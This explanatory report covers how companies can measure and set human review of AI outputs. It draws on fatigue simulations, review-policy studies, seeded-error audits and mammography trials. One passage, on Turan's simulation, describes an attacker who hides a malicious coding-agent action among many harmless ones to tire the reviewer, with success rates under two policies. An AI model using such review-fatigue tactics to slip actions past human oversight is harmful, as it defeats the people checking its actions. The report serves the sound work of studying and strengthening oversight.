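Alenezi tested one rule that seemed harmless. In the main simulation, developers who finish a change sooner start another at once, so faster coding overloads the reviewers. A separate version keeps the number of new changes at the human pace. For customer replies, the equivalent question is whether faster answers encourage customers to write more often.

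As a last check, the company tests the simulation on a real month that it didn't use to set the inputs. It feeds in that month's arrivals, staffing and review policy, and compares the simulated waits, corrections and complaints with the recorded ones. A month with an unusual event, such as a reviewer's illness or a surge after a price change, is a harder test than a quiet one.

A simulation can match the number of corrections in the company's log and still be wrong about how many errors reach customers. If reviewers make 95 corrections a week, there could be 300 errors and a catch rate of 32%, which leaves 205 errors that reach customers, or 190 errors and a catch rate of 50%, which leaves 95. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a measurement that doesn't depend on what the reviewers caught, such as a careful second check of replies they approved.

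If the company has kept reviewers' individual decisions on cases with known answers, it can also replay those decisions in place of the simulated reviewer's. Mou and colleagues trained their system on simulated people whose accuracy depended only on how far they were into the session, although real people also find some pictures harder than others. They then replayed 200 answers from each of three real people, in the original order. The system outperformed one that ignored changes in accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 in the simulation. With so few answers, the smallest of these gains could be due to chance, but the other two don't seem to result from leaving picture difficulty out of the simulation.

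## What published simulations of review policies found

The invented company has to decide how many replies its reviewers read, and which ones. Researchers have simulated both decisions for other kinds of work. A company that hasn't built its own simulation can use their results as a guide if it knows what the researchers assumed about the reviewer in each simulation.

### How many actions to review when the reviewer tires

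Turan used the straight-line fatigue curve described earlier to work out how many of a coding agent's actions a person should review. The test set contains 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and most are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

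A dangerous action, meaning one that Turan did not label safe, can get through because its score is too low for review or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Lowering the threshold makes the first less likely and the second more likely, so the best threshold is neither the lowest nor the highest.

| Reviews before the decline starts | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
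|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the reviewer with the most capacity, the difference is about 18 dangerous actions let through instead of 32, out of 83.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, so without fatigue, reviewing all 125 actions would catch every one that should be blocked. A separate calculation ignored fatigue and treated missing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The policy that scored best in that calculation sent almost everything to review.

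The result also depends on the risk score. The simulated reviewer never falls below 20% reliability, so even the last review of the day has some chance of catching a dangerous action. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the fatigue curve implies that reviewing a random 72% of actions would let about 41% of the dangerous ones through, compared with about 36% for reviewing everything. Reviewing fewer actions helped in the simulation because the ones left out were mostly safe. Only 22% of the dangerous actions got through, so the 90 reviewed actions must have included about 79 of the 83 dangerous ones. A company with a poor risk score therefore can't conclude from this study that fewer reviews would be safer.

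Two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, while only 3% of the invented company's replies are wrong. The percentages in the table also weight every dangerous action equally, although Turan counts missing an action that should have been blocked as ten times as bad as missing one that needed approval.

The labels are one person's judgment. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for risk. But the roles were designed to differ in how much risk they accept, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

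Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When 88% of the harmless actions went to review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When only 26% went to review, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded 80% of the time, as often as under the first policy. Turan calls the second policy "load-aware", but it only sets a higher threshold, which doesn't change as the reviewer tires.

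### Which cases to send when the workload is fixed

Turan changed the number of reviews but kept the same ranking of actions. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which cases a person handles, with the person's share of cases held constant. Their system, FALCON, assigns each image in a session of 100 or 200 to either the AI or a simulated person for classification, based partly on the person's workload so far. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct classification and a penalty when the person's share of the work leaves a set range.

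Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four learning-to-defer methods that treat the person's accuracy as constant. They measured accuracy at every division of the work, from the person doing everything to the AI doing everything, and averaged the results.

| Images | FALCON | Best of the four fixed methods | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 74.0% | 71.0% | 3.0 |
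| Mouse bone | 86.1% | 84.6% | 1.5 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4% | 63.3% | 1.1 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1% | 83.2% | 0.9 |

These averages understate the gain when the person and the AI share the work fairly evenly, because the averages also include cases where one of them handles everything and all the methods do the same thing.

On the first set of images, the gain was larger when the person tired faster. When every method could train on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a person who hardly tired, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. With the person who hardly tired, no way of splitting the work between the person and the AI did better than giving it all to one of them.

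The simulation's design leaves little room for FALCON to gain by tracking when the person is tired. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on how many images they have handled, not on how hard the images are, and they don't recover during a session. Someone who handles 50 images can therefore expect to get the same number right whichever 50 they receive and whenever they receive them. At an equal workload, a method can gain only by better picking the images that the AI would get wrong, or by spreading the work more evenly across sessions.

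FALCON may pick cases better because its training directly rewards correct final answers. The other methods learn from the simulated person's answers, which contain more mistakes when the person tires quickly. This could explain why the gap grows with fatigue. Tracking fatigue should be most useful for deciding how many cases to send, but a comparison at equal workload can't test that.

FALCON also beat the other four methods on the colon-tissue images when the simulated person followed the 1997 mammogram-reading curve. This tests it on one more fatigue pattern, but not with real people.

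### What a severity ranking leaves waiting

Both studies treat all errors in a category as equally bad. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) examines what happens when an organisation ranks its work by severity. It simulates an authority that receives reports of risky behaviour by AI models but has capacity for only half the work. In an average month, the authority receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts.

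Each report has a cost to handle, a potential damage, and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. Together they give the report's priority:

priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Depending on the policy, the authority handles reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority adjusted to favour a mix of risk types. Cebrian and colleagues simulated each policy 100 times over 15 months, using the first three months to set the authority's capacity. In the table, damage per unit of effort is the average damage of the handled reports divided by the average effort of handling them.

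| Policy | Average damage | Average cost | Damage per unit of effort | What it tended to leave waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 | Expert reports, such as those about AI systems whose goals conflict with human values |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 | Much the same |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 | User reports, such as those about poor user experience or content moderation |
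| Priority with a mix of types | 458 | 9.7 | 47 | Some user reports, but with more even attention across types |

For the same effort, ranking reports by priority dealt with more than twice as much damage as handling them in order of arrival. Adding the preference for a mix of types reduced that advantage only slightly. For the invented company, this suggests that reserving some review time for different kinds of reply would only slightly reduce the benefit of ranking by priority, though the exact reduction depends on how unequal the risks are.

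Which risks wait for review depends largely on the simulation's inputs. In the simulation, only users report problems with user experience or content moderation, and only experts report problems with an AI's goals or its long-term effects on society. The average expert report also involves at least five times as much damage as the average user report, so any ranking by damage will tend to place user reports lower. The simulation shows what follows if these inputs are right, but it provides no evidence that they are.

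Cebrian and colleagues then let the policy affect future reports. A source sends more reports when the authority handles a large share of them and fewer when it doesn't. A type of risk becomes rarer when the authority deals with it and gradually returns otherwise. Under these rules, experts reported more over time and users reported less, while problems with user experience and content moderation came back.

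Nobody measured these reactions, but a company could see something similar. If it responds only to serious complaints, customers with minor ones may stop writing, and the company could mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement in the AI.

Cebrian and colleagues also tested two of the policies on real data, 152,296 ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic. They estimated the damage and handling cost of each conversation from the scores of software that detects toxic language, and its accessibility from the number of turns. Ranking by priority brought forward conversations with legal or bias problems.

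This test only weakly supports the simulation. Its conversations did not come from separate groups of users and experts, so it can't show whether a priority ranking neglects user reports. It also continued until the authority had handled every conversation, so the policies differed only in the order of handling. Sorting by priority should raise the average priority of the handled cases, and in a similar check on 10,165 messages from another chatbot, that average rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

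### Replaying recorded cases in three phases

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested review policies on recorded work, which, unlike invented cases, can show which mistakes a particular AI makes and how confident it is when it makes them. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers. Their method, READY, searches for the policy that meets a reliability target at the lowest cost.

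The study's demonstration uses clinical audits, in which an AI agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The study covers 16 AI systems and 750 cases.

In the first phase, each system completes every case without human help. The evaluators record its answer, its confidence, and whether the answer matches the reference verdict.

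The second phase uses half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold. Answers at or above the threshold stand, and the others go to a person. For each threshold,

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

With a fixed cost per review, the cheapest policy is the one that reaches the target with the fewest reviews.

In the third phase, the evaluators freeze the threshold and apply it to the other half of the cases. The policy passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, not just the estimate, reaches the target. If it fails, the evaluators can't adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases, because those cases would then have helped to choose the threshold.

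The third phase matters because the threshold that looks best on the first half of the cases does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 reliability targets for each system. When they chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46% of the policies passed on the second half. Aiming five percentage points higher raised that to 95%.

The policy for GLM-5.2 failed even with that margin. For a target of 76%, it required review of only 10.9% of cases, a smaller share than for any other system. Estimated reliability on the second half was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, so the policy did not pass. Better reviewers could not have changed that result, because they saw too few of the system's answers.

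The invented company would need far more than 375 cases for such a test, because its errors are rarer. Under its routed policy, 120 of the 7,600 unread replies are wrong, or about 1.6%. It would have to check about 3,000 unread replies carefully to have even a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 2%. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours, more than a week of work for all four reviewers.

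### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audits correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Meeting the 76% target required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this difference in review rates to how well each system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

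The two systems were less evenly matched on the second half, where the researchers measured these review shares. The paper's breakdown of answers by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 got about 75% of those cases right without help and GPT-5.4 about 69%. The review shares don't depend on this gap, because the thresholds came from the first half. But the gap shows that a 0.3-point difference on 375 cases is weak evidence that two systems are equally accurate.

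Comparing models at a single reliability target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Stated confidence clusters on a few values, so Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 depends less on the choice of target, because Sonnet 5 still needed less review at a target of 80% (41.6% compared with 59.2%).

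Chatrath and colleagues found that a simple rule did about as well as confidence alone. The rule sent a person every "indeterminate" answer and any yes or no answer below a confidence threshold. Across all systems and targets, it needed review for 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, while yes and no answers were right 76% of the time. A company should therefore check whether some types of output are much less reliable than others before it builds a more complicated score.

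The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the system made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 at the 76% target narrowed from about ten points to five.

### What happens when reviewers are worse than assumed

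No one reviewed any of these audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end with the right answer. This success rate isn't the same as a catch rate, because it includes cases that the AI had already answered correctly. For Sonnet 5, about 55% of the cases sent to review were already right. If reviewers never spoil a correct answer,

success rate of review = 0.55 + 0.45 × catch rate

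so a success rate of 90% requires reviewers to catch about 78% of the errors. A success rate of 80% requires them to catch about 56%.

Reducing the assumed success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 needed review for 41.6% of cases instead of 29.6%, and GPT-5.4 for 68.8% instead of 39.2%. Nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to a person, up from one. These systems still passed because 80% is above the target.

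Part of that jump comes from the five-point margin. For a target of 76%, the second phase looks for a threshold that reaches 81%. If review succeeds only 80% of the time, even reviewing everything can't reach 81%, so no threshold qualifies and the method apparently defaults to full review. The average would probably have risen less with a smaller margin.

In this calculation, a policy needs more review to meet the target when reviewers are worse. Turan's simulation includes the reverse effect, in which more review makes reviewers worse. Neither study includes both effects, but a real team could experience them together.

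Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest success rate at which each policy would still pass: 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, with the thresholds chosen at 0.90. By the same conversion, Sonnet 5's reviewers would need to catch about 28% of the errors they see, and GPT-5.4's about 56%. Reviewers who caught only a third, like the doctors who edited AI replies to patients, would be good enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's. For a company choosing between the two systems, this difference in how good reviewers must be may matter more than the ten-point difference in review.

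### When replay gives the wrong answer

Replay works for these audits because the person reviews a case only after the AI has finished it. The threshold affects who makes the final decision but not what the AI wrote, so one set of recordings can be used to test any number of thresholds.

Reusing recorded runs doesn't work for policies in which a reviewer steps in before the agent finishes. If the reviewer corrects an agent's assumption halfway through a task, or refuses to let it run a command, the agent's later steps will differ from the recorded ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore say that such policies must be tested by running the agent again with the policy in place, or by simulating what would follow. They have not yet done this on a large scale.

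Turan's simulation models a person approving an agent's actions one at a time, but its 125 actions are separate examples, so blocking one has no effect on the next. A real agent that can't run one command may try another way to do the same thing.

For the invented company, replay works well when a single reply settles the question, but it can miscount errors in longer conversations. Suppose the AI wrongly promises a refund and repeats the promise in its next two replies, so the log contains three errors. If reviewers catch 75% of errors, a replay that treats the replies separately predicts that 0.75 errors will escape on average. But correcting the first promise would probably prevent the repeats. If every correction prevents later repeats, and reviewers have an independent 75% chance of catching each error that occurs, only about 0.33 errors escape on average.

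Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. A policy that holds more replies for review makes customers wait longer, and some will write again, but the recordings don't include those extra messages.

Reviewers may also change their behaviour, even if the AI's drafts stay the same. Replay can estimate g for a new rule, but it can't estimate the catch rate d if the rule also changes how many replies reviewers read or how often those replies are wrong. How someone reviewed 500 replies a day is a poor guide to how they would review 120.

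### How the assumed reviewer affects each result

| Study | Assumed reviewer | Result | Under a different assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan | Perfect when fresh, then worse with each item | Reviewing 64–72% of actions is safer than reviewing all of them | Without fatigue, reviewing everything is safest |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tires with each item, and is equally accurate on easy and hard ones | FALCON beats fixed methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points | With little fatigue, sharing the work brings no benefit |
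| Cebrian and colleagues | Deals successfully with every report handled | Ranking by priority deals with over twice the damage for the same effort | The advantage disappears if high-priority reports succeed less than about 42% as often as others |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Gets 90% of reviewed cases right, however many there are | Systems of similar accuracy need different amounts of review | At 80%, average review rises from 53% to 76% |

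None of the four studies observed people doing the review work it models. Lykouris and Weng's simulations of content moderation aren't based on observed reviewers either, since they assume reviewers never make a mistake. The studies therefore can't establish how much a company should review. Turan's figure of 64% to 72%, for example, applies to one set of actions and one assumed fatigue curve.

The published simulations are more useful for choosing what to review. In Turan's simulation, reviewing less helped only because most of the actions the score excluded from review were safe. FALCON's advantage at an equal workload probably comes from choosing better cases, and Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence predicted its mistakes better. A company can test its own risk score by replaying cases with known answers, if it has enough of them, without knowing anything about its reviewers.

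A company can calculate the lowest catch rate at which its preferred policy is still worthwhile, as READY does for its reliability target. That rate is 27% for the invented company's routed policy. The company has to observe its reviewers at work to find out whether they exceed that rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the AI and what share of seeded errors they catch.

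## Measuring whether review works once it is live

Suppose the invented company adopts the routed policy, and its reviewers correct 135 replies a week in the first month and 90 a week in the second. You can't tell from the correction log whether the AI now makes fewer errors or the reviewers miss more. If the AI has improved and reviewers still catch 75% of the errors in the queue, they miss 30 a week, but if the queue still contains 180 errors a week, they miss 90.

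Naito notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe. A manager who reads the 90 corrections as progress might give reviewers less time, which would lower the number of corrections again. To avoid this, the company has to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Seeded errors

The company can put known mistakes in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 28 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 70%. A standard formula gives the 95% interval around a share s measured on n seeds:

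(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The range for the true catch rate here is about 55% to 82%. All of it is well above 27%, the rate below which the routed policy loses money, so 40 seeds are enough to tell whether the policy loses money. They are too few to compare the four reviewers, because one who catches 7 of 10 seeds could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

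Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side takes about 320 seeds. At one seed per hundred replies, the company would need 13 weeks to place them, and reviewers would spend 72 minutes a week on them. Large changes show up sooner. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 seeds in the first month and 20 of 40 in the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and corrections would probably have dropped because reviewers were missing more errors.

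Seeds can make reviewers look better than they are. The people who write seeds plant only mistakes they can recognise, so seeds never test for errors caused by an outdated rule in the company's own handbook. Reviewers may also recognise a seeded reply because the customer has no real order. Seeds also make errors more common in the queue, and people catch more errors when they see them often. Adding 24 seeds a week raises the queue's error rate only from 7.5% to 8.4%, but adding 240 would raise it to about 16%.

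The catch rate also depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose reviewers catch 25 of 30 seeds with wrong figures and 3 of 10 with missing conditions, or 70% overall. If the AI's real errors are split evenly between the two types, reviewers would catch only about 57% of them. The best seeds are copies of errors that once reached customers, with the personal details changed, because seeds made from reviewers' past corrections include only mistakes that reviewers have already caught.

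Airport security uses the same method and calls it threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener should report it like any other threat, and the software then displays a message that it was artificial. Since the weapon exists only on the screen, missing it puts nobody in danger.

A seeded reply needs similar protection, because a reviewer who misses the error will press "send". The company can give each seed a hidden label and have the sending software discard anything that carries it, whatever the reviewer decides. The software must also discard seeds when a review deadline passes, or a default of releasing waiting drafts would send them to customers. As a further safeguard, it can send only replies that match an open customer request, which would block a seed that has lost its label.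 Approving a seeded refund must not trigger a payment. The company should also compare the number of seeds placed with the number discarded each day, and keep seeds out of the correction log, where they would make the AI look worse than it is.

### Two reviews of the same batch

Two independent reviews measure the AI's own errors instead of planted ones. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 replies from the routed queue without seeing each other's work. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If 50 errors are two thirds of the total, there are 75:

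total errors = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two reviewers found 70 different errors between them, so they missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

That estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the batch contained another 25 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would not change, and the estimate would stay at 75 when the true total was 100. Errors that are hard to recognise, but not impossible, cause a smaller bias. If each reviewer catches 90% of 50 easy errors and 30% of 50 hard ones, each finds 60, they share 45, and the formula gives 80 instead of 100.

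Norwegian breast screening gives an idea of how large the bias can be, because two radiologists read every mammogram independently and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers both missed. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports 752 cancers detected in 122,969 examinations. It also cites an earlier finding that 23% of the cancers the programme detected had been flagged by only one radiologist. If that share applies to the 752 and the two radiologists were equally good, the formula gives a total of about 765 cancers, so both would have missed only about 13.

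Over the following two years, doctors diagnosed 205 interval cancers that screening had not detected, though many could not have been seen at the time. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. They judged that 13% of the cancers had been missed or misread and that another 26% had been faintly visible. If the same shares applied in Norway, about 80 of the 205 cancers would have been visible at screening. At least 46 of the 205 had caught a radiologist's attention at screening but were not diagnosed then. Even if all 46 were among the visible ones, both readers would have missed about 35 visible cancers, well over twice the estimate.

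The company should therefore treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum. It also has to hide each reviewer's verdict from the other, because copying increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

### Random audits of what went out

In an audit, someone carefully checks a random sample of replies that customers have received. The sample should include replies that reviewers approved and replies that nobody read. If a share p of replies is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n audited replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 300 audited replies contain no errors, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

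*Counting the Bandages* uses this rule to calculate how many audits it takes to justify not checking an AI's drafts at all. In its example, the break-even error rate is 0.85%, and showing that the actual rate is lower requires 352 audits that find no errors.

When errors are rare, a long run of clean audits is unlikely even if the AI meets the limit. About six of the 7,600 unread replies each week contain a serious error, or 0.08%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean audits in a row, and the chance of getting them is about 9%. It will usually have to accept a looser limit on serious errors.

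Audits of approved replies also give an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose reviewers correct 135 of the 2,400 routed replies in a week and leave 2,265 unchanged. If auditors check 400 of the unchanged replies and find 8 errors, or 2%, that implies about 45 missed errors that week and a catch rate of 135/180, or 75%. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 61% to 85%.

This calculation assumes that auditors find every error. If they too catch only 75% of the errors that reach them, the reviewers' true catch rate is about 69%. The errors left after one review are probably harder to catch than average, so auditors need more time than reviewers, and access to the customer's record and the current rules. Having another AI do the audits is cheaper, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI evaluator is less effective if it tends to make the same errors as the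 system it evaluates.

Auditors shouldn't know which replies led to complaints, because a mistake looks more obvious to someone who knows it is there. According to Lång and colleagues (2021), reviewers classify more interval cancers as missed when they know that every mammogram belongs to a woman with such a cancer than when they are blinded or see the mammograms mixed with other cases.

### Complaints and later corrections

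Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they arrive late. Suppose a third of the customers who receive a wrong reply complain, half of them within a week. The 165 errors that escape each week under the routed policy eventually lead to 55 complaints, but the company has received only about 27 of them a week later. If it compares complaints about last week's replies with complaints about last month's, last week's replies will look better even if the error rate hasn't changed. It should compare replies at the same age, for example by counting complaints within 14 days of sending.

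Complaints also leave out some kinds of error almost entirely. Customers may complain when they are wrongly refused a refund, but they probably won't when they wrongly receive one. The company can estimate from an audit what share of each kind of error leads to a complaint, then use complaints as a weekly indicator while that share stays the same. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that they record harms only once they are public, so subtle failures that organisations discover internally rarely appear.

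### Signals to track every week

| Signal | Change to investigate | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | A fall, which may mean reviewers are skimming | Drafts left open while the reviewer does something else |
| Override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers block or change | A move in either direction | Fewer real corrections, if reviewers also spoil more correct replies |
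| Age of the oldest draft in the queue | A rise, which means too little capacity | Rushed reviews, or drafts released unread at the deadline |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | A fall | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Error rate in random audits | A rise | Rare serious errors, and errors the auditors miss |

A falling override rate can mean that the AI is improving, but it can also mean that reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. The team running MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, watched for a similar problem. They monitored the share of women recalled for further tests to make sure it did not drop below 2.1%, the average in the six months before the trial (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). A lower rate could have meant that radiologists were finding fewer cancers.

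Some of the weekly variation in corrections is due to chance. If the average is 135 a week, chance alone will put most weeks between about 112 and 158.

The signals are more useful together. If the queue gets shorter while review time falls, reviewers may be clearing the backlog by checking less. If corrections fall while the catch rate on seeds holds steady, the AI has probably improved, provided the seeds still resemble its current mistakes.

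### Shadow running and randomised comparison

In a shadow run, the company applies a new policy to live replies while the old policy still decides what customers receive. Suppose reviewers take a quick look at every reply, and the company wants to know whether its risk score is good enough to justify switching to the routed policy. The software records which replies the score would have selected, and auditors spend 50 hours carefully checking 1,000 random replies. If they miss nothing, they will find about 30 errors. If the score had selected 18 of these, the estimated share of errors it selects is 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. The score must select at least 42% of errors for the routed policy to beat the quick look, so this audit would only just provide enough evidence to switch.

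Reviewers can take part in a parallel run as well. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that applied two policies to the mammograms of the same 31,301 women. Under the standard policy, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the other, no radiologist read the ones that an AI classified as low risk. Because both policies covered the same women, differences between patients could not affect the comparison. A company that does this with replies needs to audit only the replies for which the two policies lead to different outcomes. But it pays for two sets of reviews, and reviewers may take less care when they know that their decision won't reach a customer.

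A randomised comparison applies one policy to a random half of the customers and the other policy to the rest. Assigning customers rather than single replies means that someone who writes twice is under the same policy both times. The company must also prevent its best reviewers from all working under one policy. In the Swedish trial, each radiologist rolled a die before every session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

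Comparing results before and after a change is easier but gives weaker evidence. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes such a comparison in Denmark's Capital Region, where the reading workload fell by 33.5% and cancer detection improved after the region introduced AI. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staff or equipment, could have contributed to the improvement in detection.

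Randomised comparisons need many cases when errors are rare. Under the quick look, 2.05% of the company's replies are wrong when they reach customers, compared with 1.65% under the routed policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, auditors would have to check about 17,800 replies under each policy. At three minutes per reply, that would take all four reviewers nearly 15 weeks. Comparing complaints instead would require no auditing, but it would require about 54,000 replies under each policy, or 11 weeks of normal traffic. It would work only if customers are equally likely to complain about an error under both policies.

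The company should measure reviewer time as well as escaped errors. *Counting the Bandages* recommends a blind audit of both groups and combines the two results in a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per item / extra escaped errors per item

A change that saves review time but lets more errors through is worthwhile only if an escaped error costs less than the reviewer time saved per extra error. For example, cutting review from three minutes to two saves one minute per reply and, based on the catch curve, lets through about 0.9 more errors per hundred routed replies. That saves about 109 minutes per extra error, worth 55 euros at the reviewers' wages. An average error in the routed queue costs 75 euros, so the company should keep the third minute.

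It should also decide beforehand which result would end the test. The Swedish team planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if the AI-supported policy had detected only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The rate at that check was 6.1 per 1,000.

### A review policy tested on 106,000 women

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Every mammogram in the control group had two readers, while in the AI-supported group only images with the top score of 10 had a second reader. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

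The scores separated the images well. In the safety analysis by Lång and colleagues (2023), about 7% of the images had a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening detected in the AI group. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7. But they may have missed some, because they knew that those scores were low and only one of them read each image.

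The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Result | AI-supported | Two readers | Difference |
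|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 | 29% higher rate, significant |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 8% higher rate, not significant |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 12% lower rate, not significant |
| Share of known cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Significant |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | None |

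The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which correspond to the company's escaped errors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported policy would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as established. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

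The trial's version of a catch rate is the share of known cancers detected at screening. It was higher in the AI group mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer turned up later. Two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, but the AI group had 420 known cases and the control group had 355. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused harm. The AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue (68 compared with 45), but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless.

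If a company's reviewers start correcting more trivial slips, its catch rate rises, but customers suffer as much harm as before. The company should therefore report the catch rate for serious errors separately.

The trial supports using a risk score to decide which mammograms get a second reader. It isn't direct evidence for leaving 7,600 replies unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could be the sole reader. The Spanish policy is closer to the company's because it left low-risk images unread. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also increased the number of women recalled by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

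Results also vary with how the AI and the radiologists share the work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares the Swedish trial's 29% increase in detection with results from two other prospective studies. Detection rose by 4% in the study where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 13.8% in the one where AI supported a single radiologist. The review reports a pooled figure but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

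### What the earlier simulations predicted

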